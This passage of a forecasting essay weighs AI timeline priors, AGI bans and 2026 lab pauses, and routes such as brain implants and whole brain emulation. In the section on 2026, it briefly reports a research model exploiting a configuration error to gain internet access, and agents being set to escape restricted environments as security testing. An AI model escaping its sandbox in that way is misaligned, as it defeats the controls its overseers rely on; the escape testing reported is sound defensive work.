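| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

An earlier start lowers the forecast by adding more years of failure. The effect is large for someone who began as an optimist and small for someone who always expected a long search. The figures for 5000 BC are misleadingly low because a year in ancient Egypt counts as much as a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the forecast for a first-trial probability of 1/300 rises from 0.22% to 3.1%.

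The same method applies to a single missing idea. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding it in the first year of looking was 1/50 and that nobody has found it by the end of 2026. The chance that researchers find it in the next ten years is then about 8% if they began looking in 1956 and about 15% if they began in 2018.

The calculation also shows how much LeCun's 70 years of disappointment should lower the estimated chance of AGI. For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/300, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 lower it only to 1/364. Anyone who uses this method and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must therefore have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds of years or more.

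Davidson gets higher figures when he counts effort instead of years. His central estimate for 2036 is 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if each is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Combining several versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

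A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, called the model useless because "first trial" has no clear meaning and a first trial gives no information about later ones. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of identical trials. But when he tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chances it gave after a few decades were within a factor of two of those from his original model. He concludes that the results depend mainly on the inputs, which he chose largely by judgement.

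The method also deliberately ignores how capable current systems are. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI was still far from AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission may now make them too low.

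## Bans, pauses and other chosen obstacles

Even if researchers find the missing ideas, people could decide not to use them. Premise (3) assumes that no such decision will last and that no catastrophe will intervene. A chosen obstacle lasts only as long as everyone able to build the technology keeps refusing to build it.

### How a ban would work

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives one of the more detailed plans. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and to use strict liability and licensing to keep companies from building AGI until they can show they can control it. At least the United States and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and an agreement would then assure each that the other was complying. A ban in one country would achieve little alone, because developers can move.

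Aguirre would have inspectors track chips, because software is hard to track when anyone can copy it. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips. Manufacturers could also build controls into each chip, such as a licence that expires or a list of the other chips it may connect to. A chip's location is hard to fake because no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that returns a signed message within one millisecond must therefore be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

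Aguirre proposes an initial cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any model's output. That is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and more than developers had used for any model when he wrote in March 2025. If training runs have kept growing fourfold each year, the largest passed the cap in about 2026. Enforcing it now might mean withdrawing models that people already use, which Aguirre considers exceedingly difficult.

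Companies and governments have a lot to lose by abstaining if others go ahead. Companies hope to capture part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating work, and governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. They lose less if rivals abstain too, or if permitted AI can supply most of the benefits.

Breaking a ban gets cheaper every year. Aguirre cites estimates that the price of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30% a year, and that the computation image-recognition programs need for the same results has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If training a forbidden system cost $1 billion when a ban began, cheaper chips alone would cut that to about $28 million after ten years. If methods also improved at the image-recognition rate, it would cost about $3,000. Inspectors would have to watch a few companies at $1 billion, thousands at $28 million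 and almost everyone at $3,000.

The $3,000 figure is probably far too low, because nobody knows whether methods would keep improving that quickly. A strict cap would also restrict the experiments that improve them. A ban that also covered large experiments and the development of better chips would therefore weaken more slowly, but would need far more inspection and hurt many more businesses. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and that governments may have to lower them or regulate capabilities directly.

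### Technologies that people have declined

Aguirre argues that AGI is not inevitable, because people have limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, among other things. He notes that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. He says militaries chose not to, and concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

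Human reproductive cloning is the best example of a nearly complete refusal. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and many of them also ban germline editing. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that human cloning may be feasible. A company claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence, and nobody has verified a human clone in the 29 years since scientists announced Dolly's birth.

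The incentive to clone people was weak, however. A cloned child is roughly a late-born twin of the donor, infertile couples usually have other options, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the monkey team got two surviving animals from 79 embryos, counting only the type of embryo that produced survivors. The United States has no federal law against human reproductive cloning, yet no American clinic openly offers it. The test for a chosen obstacle is whether builders would go ahead as soon as the ban was repealed. With human cloning they might not, so the bans may account for only part of the restraint.

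Nuclear power offered a much larger reward, since it could supply a country with electricity for decades without coal or imported oil. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a plant they had already built, and Austria has kept to that decision for 48 years. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Its government now wants to bring nuclear power back. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. High construction costs also explain part of nuclear power's decline in some countries, including the United States. But France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, China has built more than 50, and the world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2024.

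Some countries have refused a valuable technology for decades, and almost every country has refused one that few people wanted. In neither case did every major power give up something it badly wanted. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and nine countries have them despite a treaty that has limited their spread since 1970. A refusal by only some countries would also do less to stop AI than it did to stop reactors, because Austria's decision kept reactors out of Austria, while an AI system built in one country could change the whole world.

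The obvious objection to Aguirre's argument is that AI offers far greater rewards than cloning and is harder to detect than a reactor. Aguirre answers the first point by arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence, so either the Chinese Communist Party or the American government would lose power to one it built. If leaders came to believe this, they would have a selfish reason not to build one even if a rival went ahead. Many leaders believe the opposite, and no superintelligence exists to settle the question. His argument therefore shows only how the incentive could disappear.

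A leading AI training run is currently harder to hide than human cloning would be. It needs many thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, while a cloning laboratory could fit in a few rooms. Cloning has nevertheless remained rare or absent. But inspectors will keep this advantage in detecting AI training only while powerful AI needs huge amounts of computing power.

A successful ban on AGI might also leave room for transformative AI. Aguirre would permit narrow tools and general systems that people can control, and he expects them to greatly speed up medicine and science. He quotes the economist Michael Webb's view that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". If Webb is roughly right, AI could transform the world even under a permanent ban on AGI.

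### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws this exposed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company figure reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

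Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which links to a non-binding public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and hoped to gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

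*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

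Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before it lets a new model help build its successor. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If only one company added 60 to 90 days to each generation of models, it would lose a 6-to-12-month lead in about two to six generations. It would lose less time in practice, because its staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

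For the longer term, Amodei wants a law under which regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He prefers this to caps on computing power but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing the development of AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

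OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a similar proposal. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and how far superintelligence may exceed people would be subject to limits that could change over time. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If governments enforced such conditions and developers could not meet them, development would come to a lasting stop. But so far the companies have only proposed the conditions.

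Critics doubt that a leading company can slow a race while trying to win it. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too. Anthropic's defence is that being near the front lets it push rivals to adopt better safety practices. Both effects could be real, but neither would permanently halt AI development.

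Governments did less to slow development. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims include sharing good practice in testing models and warning each other of serious incidents.

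In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but they left this out of their written statements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes Trump opposing any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but she was speaking as an individual member of Congress.

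| Step | Kind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Delay of 11 days | Better security; OpenAI has resumed training |
| Anthropic's training delay | Delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic's own judgement that safety and security are good enough |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models | Repeated delay of 14 days | The passing of time |
| Amodei's law and OpenAI's standards | Proposed conditions for going on | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
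| White House accord | Voluntary oversight, with no delay | A signatory's withdrawal |
| US-China dialogue | Talks, with no delay | Either government's withdrawal |
| Ansari's proposed ban | Lasting stop, if it became law | Repeal or evasion |

### War and collapse

A war or an economic collapse could interrupt AI development without anyone choosing to stop it. Chip supply is the most exposed input, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war there could destroy factories and scatter the engineers who know how to run them. Data centres elsewhere would keep working for some years, and published research and trained models would survive.

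TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with help from experienced staff and suppliers in Taiwan. If a war cut off that help and Taiwan's chip output, replacing most of the output might take five to ten years, by a rough estimate. It would take longer if the war also stopped ASML, which needed about two decades to turn its most advanced method of printing chip patterns into a tool for mass production. War can also speed up research, as it did when governments paid for some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War.

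An economic slump would mainly reduce investment. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and recovered by 1936, so even a depression on that scale would probably delay transformative AI by years rather than generations.

The collapse of industrial civilization would be far worse, because people would lose the supply chains, universities and power grids that chip-making requires. Ancient Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants, and no city in western Europe reached that size again until London did around 1800. Survivors today might rebuild faster, since they would have books and know what is possible, but they would have less coal and oil that is easy to extract. A recovery that took two centuries would delay transformative AI without ruling it out.

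### What would make a ban last for decades

A ban is less likely to survive the longer it has to last, because each participant has to keep choosing it. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of abandoning a ban in any given year. One country's ban then has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If the ban needs two countries, and they decide independently, the chance falls to 13%, and with five countries it is below 1%. But real governments influence one another. A strong treaty could make each less likely to leave, while one departure could cause others to follow.

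A long ban would therefore have to depend on only a few members, or on one power strong enough to enforce it on everyone. Each major power would also have to believe that building the technology would harm itself, because a government that abstains only as long as its rivals do has reason to leave once it suspects them of cheating. Most people felt little need for cloning, and permitted AI tools could similarly make AGI less tempting. Accidents might convince governments that AGI would harm them. Italy voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, Germany sped up its nuclear exit after Fukushima, and Aguirre thinks a serious AI disaster may be necessary to create the political will.

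Even with enough political will, a ban would have to stay enforceable as the computing power needed to build powerful AI fell. Governments could slow that fall by controlling chip development and large experiments from the start, while powerful AI still depends on a few suppliers. If they wait until a forbidden system costs a few million dollars to build, they will have to monitor thousands of organizations. A ban lasting several years is much easier to imagine than one lasting fifty, and any ban that ends once developers prove their systems safe will last only as long as that proof takes.

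## What would count as comparable capability

Premise (4) is that if AI research stalls, another route could still deliver comparable capability. To judge whether a route could do that, we need some idea of how much added problem-solving power is enough.

One possible yardstick is the speed of discovery. For example, a route could count if it made research worldwide go ten times as fast for several decades, so that a century of progress took ten years. The figure of ten is arbitrary, but a shared threshold lets us compare very different routes.

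### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three ways an intellect could be far more powerful than a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes his example of a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would not speed up, so an eight-hour laboratory experiment would feel to that emulation like a nine-year wait.

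A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group. It does best on problems that its members can split into parts and solve separately. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals can't.

Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the other two, according to *Superintelligence 5*, part of the online guide to his book. If so, the choice of form affects when transformative capability arrives more than whether it does. But this doesn't independently support premise (4), which is about whether humanity, already a weaker kind of collective intelligence, can build better minds after AI research has stalled.

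### Five questions about any route

Transformative AI need not be superintelligent, but number, speed and quality also measure smaller gains. Two further questions are about growth, because a route that produces small gains at first may produce larger ones later.

| Question | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| How many able minds does it add? | As many as the available chips can run | As many as parents raise or doctors treat |
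| How fast do they think? | Possibly much faster than people | At about human speed |
| How far above today's best can they go? | No known limit near the human level | Perhaps well above, within the limits of a living brain |
| How cheaply do they multiply? | Copying takes minutes; each running copy needs chips and power | Each person needs an upbringing and an education |
| How soon does each improvement lead to the next? | Months, at the recent pace of AI releases | About a generation, if the improvement has to start before birth |

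The last two rows matter most over several decades. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom points out that a copied machine intelligence starts with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated, while a child starts with none. Suppose parents have 10,000 exceptional children each year from 2030, who all begin research at 25. The first would start in 2055, and by 2065 there would be only 100,000 of them. If each generation had to grow up before it could improve the method for the next, three rounds of improvement would take 75 years.

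Now compare 10,000 exceptional researchers with a million copies of one good researcher. Suppose a group's output is

R = q × s × n^λ,

where n is the number of researchers, s is their speed compared with an ordinary person's, and q is how much more each achieves than a good researcher. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the staff. Every number in this table is invented for illustration, except that the world really does have roughly ten million researchers.

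| Group | q | s | n | Output if λ = 1 | Output if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional researchers | 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Copies of one good researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| The same copies, ten times faster | 1 | 10 | 1 million | 10 million | 10,000 |
| The world's researchers today | 1 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million | 3,160 |

At human speed, the copies produce five times as much as the exceptional researchers if the work divides perfectly, but only half as much if λ is 0.5. The two groups produce the same amount when λ is about 0.65. Extra speed doesn't have this problem. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

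With λ at 0.5, ten times today's world output is about 31,600. The million copies would reach that if they ran 32 times as fast as people. About 2.5 million exceptional researchers or a billion ordinary ones would also reach it.

In some respects, the formula overstates what the copies could do. A million copies of one person start with the same knowledge and blind spots, though they could later study different subjects. If a problem is too hard for any good researcher, a million of them may make no progress on it.

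Nobody knows what λ is for science as a whole. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. The commenter blamed how ideas spread and gain recognition in science, but hadn't published the analysis. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the first experiments on it were simple and each later one was harder. This commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That doubt seems right. If harder problems explain most of the decline, extra minds still help, but every route, including AI, has to supply more of them over time.

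### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from a person's brain or send signals into it. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) describes arrays of up to 3,072 electrodes built by Musk's company Neuralink. The implant its patients receive has 1,024 (Fierce Biotech, *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*). Neuralink operated on its 26th recipient in May 2026 (Teslarati, *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*). Musk said in January that he expected a version with three times the capability by late 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, 2026).

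So far these implants restore lost abilities. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, relying on the company's own figures, says that several paralysed users can control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Paradromics, a competitor, claims more than 200 bits a second in *Platform*. In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

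An implant that made a healthy person much better at solving problems would probably need over a million connections, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's implant has, according to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). At an illustrative rate of doubling every three years, electrode counts would take about 30 years to grow that much. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so surgeons can't safely insert a million of them.

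Bostrom's objection to brain implants, quoted in a comment on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, applies however good the electrodes become. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could keep up. A device that did most of the thinking itself would be artificial general intelligence, and engineers could build that outside the body, without surgery.

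Neuralink's and Paradromics' implants mainly carry information out of the brain, whereas the retina brings it in. Another commenter saw more room for improvement in output, because people type and speak slowly. Faster output would save time, but a researcher's typing speed rarely holds up a discovery, and a better link to a computer is only as useful as the help the computer can give. If AI research stalled, that help would stop improving too.

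Benson-Tilsen also considers connecting two people's brains to each other. This wouldn't require software that helps neurons think, which nobody knows how to write, and it might need only a hundredth as many connections. He thinks it is worth trying, but says it isn't clear that the pair would be much better at hard problems. Bostrom doubts that one brain could simply download knowledge from another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

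Healthy people would also have to accept brain surgery. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious harm, but *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies of such implants are small, sometimes include patients from other studies, and lack complete long-term follow-up. Interfaces also create no new minds, require an operation for each user, and have not yet raised anyone above the normal human range.

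### Drugs and gene therapy for adults

Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs meant to improve thinking as too weak to matter. His general reason is a rule of thumb called Algernon's law. If evolution could have changed the brain to raise intelligence without drawbacks, it probably would have done so, so the easy changes that remain tend to have drawbacks. Exceptions include a brain that burns more energy, which was a liability when food was scarce but would hardly be one now.

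Small gains across a whole population can still be worth having. *SRG 4*, the part of the online guide that covers these routes, says that average intelligence scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. If scores follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15 points, another three points for everyone would nearly double the number of people above 145. By the formula above, with λ at 0.5, doubling the number of exceptional researchers would increase their output by about 40%. That would be a large benefit from public health measures, but far short of a tenfold increase.

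Gene therapy could in theory do more, by editing variants associated with higher intelligence into the brain cells of living adults. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He thinks it would work less well than changing the same variants before birth, because many of the genes have already had their effect by adulthood, the brain has passed its best periods for learning, and the edits would miss many cells. The editing tools can also damage DNA, and getting them into the brain is difficult.

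A gene-editing treatment that worked on adults could have a fast effect, because they would not need two decades to grow up. If it turned a quarter of the world's ten million researchers into exceptional ones, it would meet the illustrative threshold within years. But nobody has shown that gene editing can raise an adult's intelligence at all, and the limit of 30 to 45 points is one person's estimate.

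### Better organizations

Organizations can solve problems that no individual can, and people keep finding ways to improve them. *SRG 4* lists better communication, incentives that match the organization's aims, less bureaucracy and better ways of pooling information. But AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded them altogether because they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many things; nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example.

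Comparable capability doesn't require a single intellect. People went through the agricultural and industrial revolutions without any new kind of mind, helped by writing, money, printing and scientific societies. Organizations have already contributed to changes of the required size, so the evidence for them is better than the evidence for implants or gene therapy.

The difficulty is speed, since those improvements took centuries and the internet connected billions of people without making research ten times as fast. Benson-Tilsen thinks progress is slow because nobody can observe or fully understand how people think, so a method that works in one research group is hard to copy or repair in another. The commenter who blamed organization for the decline in advances per scientist was much more hopeful, and thought that fixing science's known problems would have effects like those of a sudden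 leap in machine intelligence. If λ is low because of how scientists organize themselves, reform could help a great deal, but nobody has yet demonstrated a reform with an effect close to the size the commenter expected.

### What counts as AI

Whole brain emulation and genetic enhancement before birth are more serious candidates, but an emulated human generally already counts as AI under the common definitions. The AI Impacts survey's definition covers machines and Davidson's covers software, and an emulation is software running on a machine. Neither definition depends on how the system was built. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats emulation as a form of AGI.

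The first emulation might still fail these tests. It could cost far more to run than a human worker, which both definitions rule out, and a copy of one physicist would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's requirement of outperforming professionals in every occupation. Cheap emulations of many specialists might together meet all of the definitions.

A forecaster who takes a survey's probability of AGI and then adds a probability for emulation may count the same event twice. The overlap is probably small, because few leading AI researchers regard emulation as a likely route. Genetic enhancement causes no overlap, since an enhanced person is not a machine.

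The status of neuromorphic AI is less obvious. In The Conversation, Bostrom describes it as AI that borrows elements from the brain without being biologically realistic. Eth treats it as a separate pathway because it needs different knowledge. In his account, AI designed from scratch needs AI research and hardware, while neuromorphic AI needs neuroscience and hardware. Emulation also needs neuroscience and hardware, but he argues that it needs microscopic probes that can record activity inside the synapses of a living brain as well. Neuromorphic designers could do without the probes if they found the brain's general principles some other way.

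Eth's main concern is safety. He agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of the three pathways, since it would be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a person's compassion. But he wants emulation to come first, because fast, carefully chosen emulated people might design other AI more safely. Bostrom leans towards AI designed from scratch, because it would spare humanity a second dangerous transition. Neither argument shows which pathway is most likely to succeed.

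For forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, neuromorphic AI belongs with ordinary AI research. It produces the same kind of software, which runs on the same chips, and the two have no clear boundary because today's neural networks already borrow from the brain. If neuroscientists discovered a principle that let AI developers overcome a stall, that would support premise (2) rather than premise (4), because the discovery would supply a missing idea. A ban on AGI or a lasting shortage of chips would stop neuromorphic AI as well.

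## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation could give engineers a machine with human abilities before anyone understood how intelligence works. They would copy a brain's parts and the connections between them, and a close enough copy would think as the original did. Chalmers based one of his arguments for human-level AI on this possibility. It also bears directly on premise (4), because human brains already use whatever ideas LeCun and Benson-Tilsen find missing from today's AI, and a copy would use them too.

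### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the central distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same causal processes as the brain, down to some chosen level of detail.

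A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

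Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. It may have to include hormones, individual proteins or the glial cells that surround neurons, and only experiments can settle this. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, gives his own minimum in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*: a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuronal cells and hormones, an accurate model of neural activity, and the changes in wiring which that activity causes. No existing model of any animal has all four.

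### From a brain to a program

Researchers begin by recording as much brain activity as they can while the animal is alive. After its death, they fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, then image it using one of two methods, both of which destroy it. They can cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Or they can soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls tiny structures apart until a light microscope can distinguish them. This second method, expansion microscopy, also lets them label particular proteins, most of which an electron microscope can't show.

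Software then follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. An early effort on the fly brain took 11.2 hours of human work per neuron, while the later FlyWire project took 19 minutes. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts had corrected only 104 of about 16,000 cells when they released the data, and each had taken more than 3.5 hours. At that pace, correcting a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years.

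The figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About 50% | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% | Single circuits, such as eye control |
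| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, under 0.0001% | About 100 with one probe | Full neuron count, with guessed wiring |

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to the signals it receives. Researchers have to work that out from recordings or predict it from the cell's shape and chemistry. In mammals they will have to rely mostly on prediction, because microscopes can pick out single living cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure much of both, and then apply what they learn to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that the same relationship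 would hold in mammals.

The last steps are running the model and checking it against the animal. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and watch how it behaves. A good match is weaker evidence than it seems, because quite different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. Silencing the same neurons in the model and the animal and comparing the effects is a harder test. Researchers do this routinely in flies, but surgeons can't silence single neurons in a living person. However, researchers could also test an emulated person by asking it questions.

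### The cost of a connectome

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome, in 2025 dollars, has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome of 1986 to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would still cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what a mouse connectome would require. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then correct the tracing for another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might last 17 years. Schons writes that this estimate made brain emulation look absurd to him. He now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and he credits three advances:

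- Expansion microscopy can enlarge tissue about twentyfold, so light microscopes can replace electron microscopes.
- The research organization E11 Bio found a way to give neurons distinct combinations of proteins, which show up as different colours and make the cells easier to tell apart.
- Google's PATHFINDER software can check the tracing of about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

Schons's estimate works out to about $1.40 per neuron, some 70 times cheaper than the zebrafish work, but it is a projection from small trials. E11 Bio tested its method on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse brain, roughly 1/45,000 of the whole. At PATHFINDER's rate, checking a 500 mm³ mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, so finishing in five years would take about 170 streams of checking running in parallel, day and night. That is feasible, but no laboratory has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution.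 The largest projects under way aim for 10 mm³, or 2–3% of a mouse brain.

A human brain has 2,400 to 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. If costs grew in proportion, Schons's $100 million for a mouse brain would become $240–300 billion for a human one. Slow scanning is a large part of the problem. The best demonstration of expansion microscopy at the necessary resolution imaged about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need nearly 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Another type of microscope records images 56 times as fast, but its resolution is far too low. If engineers combined that speed with the necessary resolution, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. They would cost $3–4 billion at the fast type's current price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, excluding staff, chemicals and computers.

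The images would also take up an enormous amount of storage. At 10 nanometres per pixel in every direction, images of a fly brain take up about 80 terabytes, a mouse brain about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Researchers have compressed existing scans by a factor of 128 without spoiling the tracing, and the same compression would reduce the human total to around 20 exabytes. The wiring diagram would need only a few petabytes, so a project could delete most images once it had traced them, provided it was sure it had missed nothing.

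### What the fly models do

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much a connectome can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of almost the entire fly brain, with over 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from the FlyWire map. Incoming signals push each model neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if it crosses a threshold. In simplified form,

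τ dVᵢ/dt = V₀ − Vᵢ + gᵢ.

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i*, V₀ is its resting level, τ sets how slowly it drifts back, and gᵢ is the input from other neurons. Each time neuron *j* fires, gᵢ changes by

W × sⱼ × Aᵢⱼ.

Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome, and sⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain. For example, if a neuron receives 10 synapses from an excitatory cell and 4 from an inhibitory one, and both fire, its input rises by 6W.

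Shiu's team fitted only one number, W. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% matched the results of laboratory experiments, mostly on feeding and on grooming the antennae. This is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same electrical properties, and it shows that wiring carries a lot of information about such reactions. But feeding and grooming are short, well-studied responses. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and the model leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and most chemical signals that change how circuits behave.

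In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body, which then performed several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code for the brain, which builds on Shiu's model, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body. Without that code, outsiders can't tell how much of the movement came from the connectome. Lifelike movement alone proves little, because another research group has made a simulated fly walk and fly realistically using an ordinary artificial neural network with no fly wiring. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse within two years, though Schons's optimistic schedule allows five years for the mouse's wiring alone.

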